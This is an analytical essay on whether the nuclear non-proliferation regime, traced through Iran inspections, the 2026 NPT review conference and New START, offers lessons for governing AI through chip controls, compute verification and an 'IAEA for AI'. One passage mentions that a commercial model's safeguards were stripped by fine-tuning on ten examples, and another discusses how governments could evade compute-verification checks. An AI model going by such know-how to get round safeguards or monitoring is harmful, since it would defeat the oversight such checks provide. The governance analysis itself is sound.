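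Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and to accept the Additional Protocol's tougher inspections. The aim was to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted their nuclear sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions.

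If American pressure had restrained Iran, more pressure should have produced more restraint, or at least a better deal. Iran should have kept to the limits if the institution had restrained it, because the other five powers were still in the deal and the inspectors were still working.

Neither prediction matched events well. Iran kept to the limits for about a year while European governments looked for ways to preserve trade, but European companies would not risk losing the American market. From mid-2019 Iran broke the limits one by one. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

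The deal's limits were temporary and it did not cover missiles, as supporters of the American exit point out. But the caps on enrichment and on the size of the stockpile would have lasted until January 2031, and Iran broke them more than eleven years early, most likely because of the American exit.

The case supports Backovsky and Bryson. Iran's programme shrank when Washington offered sanctions relief and the IAEA could confirm that Iran had earned it. The inspectors could not sustain the deal without the United States, because they had nothing to offer Iran in return for compliance. American sanctions could not restore it either. Iran had little reason to comply once it expected punishment either way, as Coe's criticism of Miller would predict.

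### Inspections in Iran after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because Iran had failed, through years of investigation, to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the attack.

Bombing Iran's inspected nuclear sites stopped a programme that sanctions had not, as someone who trusts in American power would expect, but it also destroyed the cooperation that inspection depends on, as someone who trusts in the institution would expect. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran's parliament then suspended cooperation with the agency, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's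 *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the strikes. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. The agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one weapon, so the stock could supply about ten if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the enriched uranium remain at one site, enough for nearly five weapons. Its guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but inspectors have not seen it since June 2025.

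Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency admits it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

Diplomacy has not restored what the inspectors lost. Iran and the IAEA agreed on 9 September 2025 to restart cooperation, but Britain, France and Germany had already triggered the return of the UN sanctions lifted in 2015, and these resumed on 28 September. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran said it would suspend the new arrangement but stay in the NPT. A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah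 Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that nuclear facilities came under attack in this war too.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The four Western governments behind the resolution argued that the agency's statute required the board to report Iran. In a statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they also listed five meetings since June 2025 at which the board had refrained from doing so.

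The vote gives some support to each explanation. The June 2025 resolution finding Iran in breach had passed with 19 votes, so the board's support for holding Iran to its obligations had not collapsed after two of the governments demanding compliance, or their allies, bombed the country. Some of the board's members had changed between the votes, so the two are not strictly comparable. But Russia and China, which had voted to report Iran in 2006, now voted against. They joined Iran in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), and either can veto new sanctions. The inspectors can still produce a finding that most of the board accepts, but they cannot make the great powers agree on how to respond, and Coe and Vaynman's theory says the regime needs that agreement most.

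Iran blames the attacks for the breakdown. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports Iranian ambassador Reza Najafi's argument that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. The four Western governments reply that a country cannot suspend its safeguards obligations. A second statement from them, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), cites the IAEA's view that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors away. The governments have the better legal case, and the attacks cannot excuse Iran's earlier failure to explain the uranium traces. Iran's practical worry is still reasonable, because information about where the uranium is would help anyone planning another strike as well as inspectors, and Iran says that Trump continues to threaten its nuclear sites.

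At the start of December 2026 the United States and Iran were still far apart. The only inspection in the latest quarter was at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, on 12 to 15 September, within a week of the board's vote. The United States wants one comprehensive deal that reopens the Strait of Hormuz, brings back inspectors and disposes of the highly enriched uranium, according to Higashi's *An Iran-US deal is still possible* (2026). Iran prefers to go step by step, as in a memorandum the two governments signed in June, which gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear questions. Iran's security chief also insists that the enriched uranium will stay in the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

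Iran might also leave the treaty. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense argument among the country's elite. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reports a senior member of parliament's statement on 23 November that several withdrawal bills are ready and await a decision by the leadership.

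Iran is not known to have built a bomb, and defenders of the American and Israeli strikes on its enrichment plants can fairly say that it has far less equipment for making one. But the strikes also ended the monitoring that could have shown whether they worked, and without inspectors nobody outside Iran can account for the uranium. The longer-term risk is that other governments will notice that Iran, which let inspectors in and had no nuclear weapon, was bombed, while North Korea, which expelled inspectors and built one, was not.

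### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the NPT met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, between the second war and the June memorandum. The 1995 extension suggests that American leadership produces agreement. If so, a conference at which Washington was a party to the main dispute should have failed, and this one did. But members also defended the treaty's rules against the United States, as would be expected if they value the treaty for its own sake.

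The dispute over Iran at the 2026 NPT Review Conference started on the first day, when the United States objected at length to Iran's becoming one of the conference's 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial job. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the final deadlock to a paragraph stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on the paragraph, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities.

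The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, could have put the draft to the conference and made one side block it in public. Instead, he announced that there was no agreement, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). This was the first time the conference had failed three times in a row. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied.

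The draft had other problems besides Iran. To save it, Viet had cut paragraphs on North Korea's weapons, on the safety of that Ukrainian plant and on allies that rely on another country's nuclear weapons. In *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, Wan (2026) thinks that blaming the reference to Iran hides the draft's other weaknesses. Elbahtimy observes that by the last day, many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the draft passed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran also blocked Viet's proposal to at least agree on a better review process.

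The five recognised nuclear-weapon states quarrelled about one another's arsenals throughout but still worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The final draft asked them only for "constructive dialogue". This cooperation was narrower than the superpower collusion of the 1960s because it protected the five states' privileges without doing anything to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

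Members did agree to reaffirm their general support for the treaty and to hold the next conference in 2031. A large majority also kept language supporting the 1996 nuclear test ban in the draft, over strong American opposition. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls this a bright spot. It is decent evidence that members care about a norm that Washington is not promoting, although the draft never took effect.

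*States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), an Arms Control Association press release, complains that American leadership, "always critical" to the treaty's success, was lacking. The record supports this only in part. American effort made the difference in 1995, but a more flexible American delegation in 2026 would still have faced Russian objections on Ukraine and North Korea. At the 1985 conference, according to Chatham House, Washington and Moscow put their differences aside to reach agreement even though their arsenals were near their peak. This suggests that cooperation between rivals was missing in 2026, and the United States could not have provided it alone.

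When a conference fails to agree on a document, the treaty's obligations stay in force and inspectors keep working under their existing agreements. Earlier conferences failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and no country has joined the nine nuclear-armed states since the last successful one, in 2010. Elbahtimy finds such reassurance misguided, because a treaty's strength depends on its political authority and on governments' willingness to keep investing in it. He may well be right, but the damage would show up before any new country acquired nuclear weapons, for example in governments refusing stricter inspections or declining to enforce sanctions. It would also be hard to undo. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *Risky Business* that the political conditions that produced the treaty no longer exist.

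### New START and the doubts of American allies

The New START treaty, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped taking part in its inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. Kimball notes that the two countries now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Russia proposed keeping to the treaty's limits for another year, and at the review conference Russia and China were still urging the United States to consider the proposal.

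Gibbons found evidence that disarmament promises brought few countries into the NPT. If that is right, the end of New START should not drive many out. Those who stress fairness would expect non-nuclear states to gradually become less willing to accept new duties. Ten months is too short to test either prediction. No country has left the NPT over New START, but six non-nuclear states, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, complained after the conference that they had shown flexibility and the nuclear-weapon states had not.

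American allies are a more immediate test, because several could build a bomb and have begun to doubt American protection. If that protection restrained them, some should start weapons programmes as their confidence falls, but if their treaty commitments did, they should look for security in ways the NPT allows.

So far, European allies have mostly looked for another protector rather than building their own nuclear weapons. In March 2026 France announced an expanded policy of "forward deterrence", which extends nuclear cooperation to eight European partners (Sethi and Samudra 2026). At the review conference, several Western European governments worked hard to show that their nuclear arrangements complied with the letter of the NPT, which suggests they still think the treaty matters.

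South Korea is the most likely exception. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a research group in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans favoured building a bomb. The government has stayed non-nuclear but asked for more nuclear technology. In November 2025 Washington agreed to support a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing of spent fuel in South Korea, after resisting both for decades. The NPT allows both if South Korea accepts inspection, and both would shorten its path to a weapon. At the review conference, its diplomats joined Japan, Australia and Canada in pressing to keep the demand that North Korea disarm.

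American allies still have American protection, and American troops remain in South Korea, Japan and Germany, so this restraint does not yet show that the treaty could keep them from building nuclear weapons if that protection ended. Their confidence in the guarantee has weakened, but none of them has yet had to decide without it whether to stay in the treaty or build a bomb.

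## Which conditions of the nuclear case hold for AI

Threats, inspections and superpower deals limited a technology that needs scarce material, large plants and, nearly always, a government to pay for them. AI shares only some of these features, so an explanation that is right about nuclear weapons could still be a poor guide to AI. Each explanation relies on particular conditions. Leadership works best when the leader is far ahead and has something to offer or withhold. Joint enforcement needs rivals who both want to stop other countries from getting the technology. An international institution needs violations that inspectors can find and a bargain that governments think worth joining.

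### What researchers use the analogy for

Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included only works that were mainly about AI, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations.

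Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is how societies initially try to control a powerful new technology. Toby Ord, for instance, concludes from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that an AI developer could not rely on secrecy to buy time for safety work. The second is rivalry between states. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, safety research can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The third is international institutions and agreements, where researchers often discuss an "IAEA for AI". The fourth is domestic regulation, where some researchers want AI developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set threshold, as nuclear operators do.

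Hatz finds that the common criticism that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare overlooks how researchers use the comparison. Many reject copying any single institution. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that ambitious ideas can get a serious hearing. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Differences can also be instructive if they show why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

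This is a fair defence of the analogy, but it sets a low standard, because a comparison can suggest many ideas and still mislead about what would work. Hatz's selection also favours the analogy, because anyone who dismissed it without studying a nuclear case would not have qualified.

### The argument that non-proliferation is the wrong framework

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both cited the IAEA as a model for AI governance. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue against this for three reasons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

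The first difference is that AI has far more uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of splitting the atom is the bomb. AI is useful in almost every industry and is not itself a weapon. The second is that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. Horowitz and Kahn see the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. The third is that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but in 2025 they considered the idea ambiguous and unproven. They would rather build AI governance on standards bodies like those for aviation and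 telecommunications.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, the IAEA historian Röhrlich points out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay between safe and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. This is a reply to the claim that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI does not. Governments drew the line through long political, legal and technical negotiations, and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof. In 2015, for example, negotiators set Iran's enrichment limit at 3.67 per cent, though no law of physics makes uranium safe at that level.

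This reply also weakens the contrast between a bomb, which a country either has or lacks, and AI, which improves by degrees. Countries approach a bomb by degrees too, and the non-proliferation regime sets limits well before they have one. But negotiators knew what they were trying to prevent, and they could calculate how far a given stock of uranium was from a weapon. The equivalent calculation for AI is much less reliable. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that some of the most dangerous changes to a model take almost no computing. In one 2024 experiment, researchers compromised a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

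Describing the regime as an export cartel fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group but leaves out the inspections that reassured governments about their neighbours. Inspections, like export controls, depend on an input that can be controlled, so if AI lacks one, every explanation of the regime's success would be hard to apply to AI.

### Chips and fissile material

Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to fissile material. Uranium ore is fairly common, and North Korea mines its own, but enriching it or making plutonium in a reactor takes large specialised plants. Likewise, silicon is everywhere, but very few factories can turn it into an advanced processor. The supply of advanced chips depends more heavily on a few companies than the supply of fissile material ever has. Nvidia, an American company, dominates their design, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones, using machines that only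 ASML in the Netherlands can supply.

Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips. Smuggling also weakens the controls. According to Gomes, by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in the largest data centres but enough for a serious AI project.

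A more basic difference is that the amount of fissile material in a bomb stays roughly the same, while the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The estimate does not cover training, and training the best new models still takes enormous data centres. But this fall in computing needs means that chip controls can delay the spread of a particular ability without preventing it.

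Once someone has trained a model, others can copy it. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. The closest nuclear parallel is the warhead design that Libya bought from smugglers, but a design is useless without fissile material. Weights are much nearer to the finished product, because anyone with enough chips can run them, and smaller models run on a laptop.

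Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the best closed ones. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had more than two million public models by 2025. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering an alternative would push users towards smugglers, foreign providers and unmonitored private machines. That seems likely for models already in circulation, which no government can recall, but the argument is weaker against controls on a more dangerous model that no one has released yet.

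Whether AI has a controllable input depends on which AI a rule covers. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that others can monitor. Training the most advanced models still fits this description. Vermeer thinks the governance of genetic engineering may be a better precedent for dangerous AI that is easy to get.

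### What an inspector could find

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about inspection than most. The study covers non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. For each kind of agreement, the strongest inspection system in wide use has had no known major failure. Few governments have tried to cheat under these systems, however, so the record is encouraging but not conclusive.

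Weaker systems failed, most seriously in Iraq. Baker reports that, according to experts, the negotiators who designed IAEA safeguards expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, and thought most countries could not build a complete set of them. When these assumptions proved wrong, the remedy was a new agreement that each country could refuse. Baker advises governments to start inspecting AI on a small scale, under rules that let inspectors expand their work quickly if political will appears.

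Baker proposes that the inspectors check chips. Each chip could keep a log of its activity that shows any tampering, and inspectors could confirm that a data centre's chips were present and unaltered. Inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less, by a rough calculation. Protecting secrets during inspections is harder, but arms control offers precedents. For example, American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads under soft covers that hid the design.

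Under the approach in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to check both that declared computing followed the rules and that nobody was doing undeclared computing on a large scale, defined as using thousands of AI chips for several months.

Checking declared computing could work much like accounting for nuclear material. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and its owner reports running them for 60 of the last 100 days, but power meters show they were busy for 90. The owner then has to explain 300,000 unreported chip-days, which could have been used for a secret training run. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

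Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, any of which could in principle catch a violation by itself:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The three methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, but it is unclear how well they would work. A determined government could probably get round the three technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. Undeclared data centres are a further difficulty, because chips give off no radiation that would reveal them. A very large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity, but a government could spread its chips over several smaller sites.

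Jane Vaynman, who helped develop the theory of superpower collusion, is much more sceptical. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, she and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors who examined a country's AI models, data and code might learn a great deal about its weapons and industry, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's other military forces. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments would be unwilling to reveal so much.

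Their objection is most convincing against a rule on military AI, because inspectors would have to work out what each system was for. Baker's approach partly avoids this problem, because a rule covering every training run above a certain size would not require inspectors to know whether a model was for military or civilian use. They might still need to know what the chips were computing, and the tools for checking this without exposing secrets are not ready.

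The treaty against biological weapons shows what can happen when protecting secrets takes priority over checking compliance. It has no inspections, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance because it worried about companies' secrets. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme in violation of the treaty until defectors exposed it.

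### How far ahead the United States is

In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China had about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites. China also still makes far fewer advanced chips than Nvidia sells. But the American lead in AI capabilities is much smaller. Chinese developers have repeatedly come within months of the best American models, whereas the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years.

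Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one dominant country could set the rules for AI. They argue that AI development is too widely spread and lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a highly capable model despite American export controls. Its success is good evidence that the controls did not stop China from competing, but it does not show that AI has no choke points. The chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, are clear examples.

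Nicholas Miller's research on sanctions suggests that American leverage would work on countries that depend on the United States, since threats restrained such countries in the nuclear case. Many countries now depend on it for advanced chips and cloud computing. A study that Gomes cites found that only 30 countries have public cloud centres offering the chips used for AI. Washington could trade access for good behaviour in most of the world, as it once did with reactor fuel. But China is the country it most needs to influence, and each new restriction gives China more reason to stop depending on American technology. Washington also cannot control the supply alone, because the key machines and factories are in the Netherlands and Taiwan.

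American leadership also requires a government that wants to lead. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have set conditions on chip exports to most of the world. According to NIPP, an American defence think tank, the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation.

### Agreement on the danger

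Several works in Hatz's review note that the world saw at Hiroshima what nuclear weapons do, but has had no comparable warning about AI. Röhrlich finds this contrast too simple. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought that nobody could stop the bomb from spreading, and governments took more than a decade to set up the first international nuclear authority. People agreed that the bomb was dangerous well before they agreed that its spread was, and in the 1950s the United States was still sharing nuclear weapons with its allies.

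Governments have been inconsistent about the danger of AI. More than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at a British summit in 2023 that advanced AI could do harm if people deliberately misused it or if it acted against its makers' intentions. In February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

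In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called the November dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Chinese state media kept using "artificial intelligence" (e.g., Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*).

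The two governments now treat AI as a possible source of trouble between them. This makes Horowitz and Kahn's doubts about the danger look dated, though they wrote only 15 months earlier. But a channel for reporting incidents falls far short of an agreement on what nobody should build.

### Whether the rivals want to stop others

In the 1960s, the superpowers restrained their own allies from acquiring nuclear weapons, partly because each feared the other would start arming its allies. By contrast, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish the weights of models close to the best in the world, and some American companies have published weights too. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has treated the spread of AI as a loss in the way that the United States and the Soviet Union came to treat the spread of nuclear weapons.

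Vaynman and Volpe think a deal between two governments would not be enough, because the European Union and others have significant capabilities, and companies may matter as much as states. They propose a wider cartel of leading states and companies. But the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in large AI clusters. If they agreed to restrict the training of the most advanced models, few others could defy them for long without their chips.

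Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that restraint on AI would need mutual vulnerability, as the NPT did. They think a similar agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean and see a benefit in holding back together. Their argument fits the failure to agree on nuclear controls in 1946 and the success of the NPT in 1968, but this one comparison cannot prove it because so much else changed between those dates.

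If they are right, the American lead in computing is an obstacle to a joint agreement, because a government that is five times ahead may prefer to win. The two nuclear explanations therefore have conflicting implications for AI, since a large lead makes American leadership easier and an agreement harder.

James Fearon, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, suggests that winning would be worth less than it seems because the leader in AI would remain vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. He doubts that even very advanced AI would let a country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or block every missile fired in return. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect key systems from outside networks. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of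 mass destruction.

That danger is the best candidate for a shared interest because, like the spread of the bomb in the 1960s, it threatens both countries and comes from neither government. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that leaders act on what they believe. A government that feared the other was about to gain the power to disarm it might attack first, even if Fearon is right that such power is out of reach.

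### A bargain worth joining

In Verdier's model of the NPT, a state joins if the rewards and penalties on offer at least match its net gain from the weapon. This condition is harder to meet for AI. AI's value includes economic growth and scientific progress as well as military strength, so a country would give up more by accepting a strict limit than it did by forgoing the bomb. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability also keeps falling, which raises the net gain. For example, if having the technology is worth 100 and costs 60, the rewards and penalties must total at least 40. If the cost falls to 20, they must total at least 80.

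Wasil and colleagues observe that the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons both attract members by helping them with peaceful technology. They suggest that an AI agreement could likewise share safe applications. Many countries would value access to computing because they have little of their own. Access to models is a weaker offer as long as anyone can download a good one for free. If Swango is right, the NPT's promise of nuclear technology had the same weakness.

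An agreement that limited only the most advanced training runs would require little of most governments, which could not afford such a run anyway. Many might sign it, as they did the NPT, but the number of signatures would be weak evidence that the agreement restrained anyone, as it is for the NPT. These governments might also resent the agreement. Hatz notes that a club of advanced states could deepen the divide between countries with the technology and countries without it, a complaint that non-nuclear states have made for decades.

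### Companies in place of governments

Governments controlled the most dangerous nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems and own most of the chips. The difference is smaller than it seems, because although the NPT binds governments, companies own many of the plants that the IAEA inspects, and national laws oblige them to let inspectors in. Governments could regulate data centres in the same way. The American case against chip smugglers shows that a state can already police the chip trade.

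The larger difficulty is that governments may not want to restrain their own companies. Baker and colleagues find that lawmakers in both the United States and China backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other country. They also report that some leading companies fell short of their own safety commitments under competitive pressure. Vaynman and Volpe are more hopeful, because companies have sometimes joined restrictive agreements to win government business or avoid losing access to a market. But this gives a government influence only over companies that want something from it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, neither the company nor its government can control who uses them.

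### Which explanation fits AI best

AI comes closest to meeting the conditions for joint enforcement by two rivals. The United States and China have most of the computing power, either could undermine a limit the other tried to impose alone, and both have reason to fear what small groups might do with advanced AI. But they have not yet decided that stopping others matters more than competing with each other, and the September agreement is only a small step in that direction.

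The conditions for American leadership hold in part. Washington has leverage over countries that need its chips, but little over China, and its lead in AI itself lasts only months. Of the three explanations that credit the regime, the one based on a legitimate institution has the conditions furthest from being met. The technical means of inspection are unfinished, the bargain is weak, and no AI inspectorate has had close to the 13 years the IAEA had to win governments' trust before the NPT came into force. Engineers and governments could change some of this if they started now.

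The sceptics' explanation of the nuclear record fits AI worst. Mueller, Hymans and Solingen argue, for different reasons, that most governments had little use for a bomb, whereas nearly every government and large company wants better AI. If low demand is much of the reason so few countries built the bomb, limits on AI would have to hold back far more countries and companies that want what the limits forbid.

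## AI governance proposals built on leadership, on an institution, or on both

Joint enforcement by two rivals is the explanation for the nuclear regime's success that fits AI best, but most of the well-known proposals for governing AI are not based on it. Some rely on American control of the chip supply, some on an international agency, and some on both. Several partial versions already exist, so we can compare what the designers wanted with what governments have agreed to.

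### Withholding chips from rivals

The United States already runs the simplest leadership scheme. Since October 2022, its Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American officials write the rules and investigate violations, and American courts punish them. Japan and the Netherlands added controls on chipmaking machines after American lobbying.

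Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go much further. They would deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea chips, cloud computing, chip designs, software and trained engineers, and they would not negotiate a treaty. They argue that a treaty would bind only one side, because American courts would enforce it against American companies while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They add that China is behind in advanced models and hardware, so it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone down.

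The first argument depends on whether inspectors could detect cheating, which is uncertain but not hopeless. The second argument can also support a limit. If China would gain from a limit because it is behind, it has a reason to want one, and Washington could ask for something in return.

Denial is also hard to enforce. Dodge and Hochberg cite a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organisations trying to access restricted chips through cloud services. They report estimates that the West's hold on the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict controls could secure the longer figure. (They note that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing these figures.) Even ten years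 would only be a delay, which they want the United States to use to develop AI as fast as it can.

The United States tried to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as well as from its enemies, but it lets American companies sell advanced chips to most of its allies. American chip controls are therefore closer to the Cold War embargo on selling technology to the Soviet bloc than to non-proliferation. The Biden administration's withdrawn rule was more like non-proliferation, because it would have capped chip sales to many friendly countries too.

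Governments targeted by the export controls can easily see them as a cartel that protects American companies. The best reply is that the controls don't need the target's consent. China can't veto American export licences the way the Soviet Union could veto the Baruch Plan. Washington does need help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and the countries that smugglers use, and companies in some of those countries lose sales when their governments help. Those governments are more likely to accept the loss if they believe the controls prevent a real danger. President Trump made that harder to believe in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell China its H200 chips if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

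### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

The *Superintelligence Strategy* of 2025 is closer to non-proliferation. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. As Hatz summarises it, one part of the strategy would use AI to make the United States more competitive. The deterrence part holds that a country might not try to dominate the world with superintelligence if its rivals could attack the infrastructure it depended on. The non-proliferation part aims to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors such as terrorists.

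It has three main tools. Governments would track advanced chips, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft and build in technical barriers to misuse, for example to stop a customer from getting help with a biological weapon. A government could do most of this at home without a treaty or foreign inspectors.

Threatening a rival's data centres while hoping that the rival will help keep AI from terrorists resembles what the superpowers did in the 1960s, when they aimed missiles at each other and drafted the NPT together.

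Open-weight models are a bigger problem. If American companies guard their weights but a Chinese company publishes an equally dangerous model, a terrorist can download the Chinese one. American leadership can secure American models and limit who gets the chips, but this part of the strategy also needs joint enforcement, because it works only if China stops its companies from publishing the most dangerous models.

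### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers used the systems. It would leave projects below the threshold alone. According to Klein and Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the idea. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again said that the world may need something like the IAEA.

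OpenAI's short proposal did not settle who would control the agency. One model is the IAEA's board of 35 governments. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's member states elect the other 22 for two-year terms. Most questions need a simple majority, which is 18 votes if all 35 governments vote, so the 22 elected members can outvote the other 13. But choosing the director general takes two-thirds, or 24 votes, so the 13 can together block a candidate. An AI agency with the same rules would give the leading AI countries some control over who ran the inspections, but neither the United States nor China could block a finding alone.

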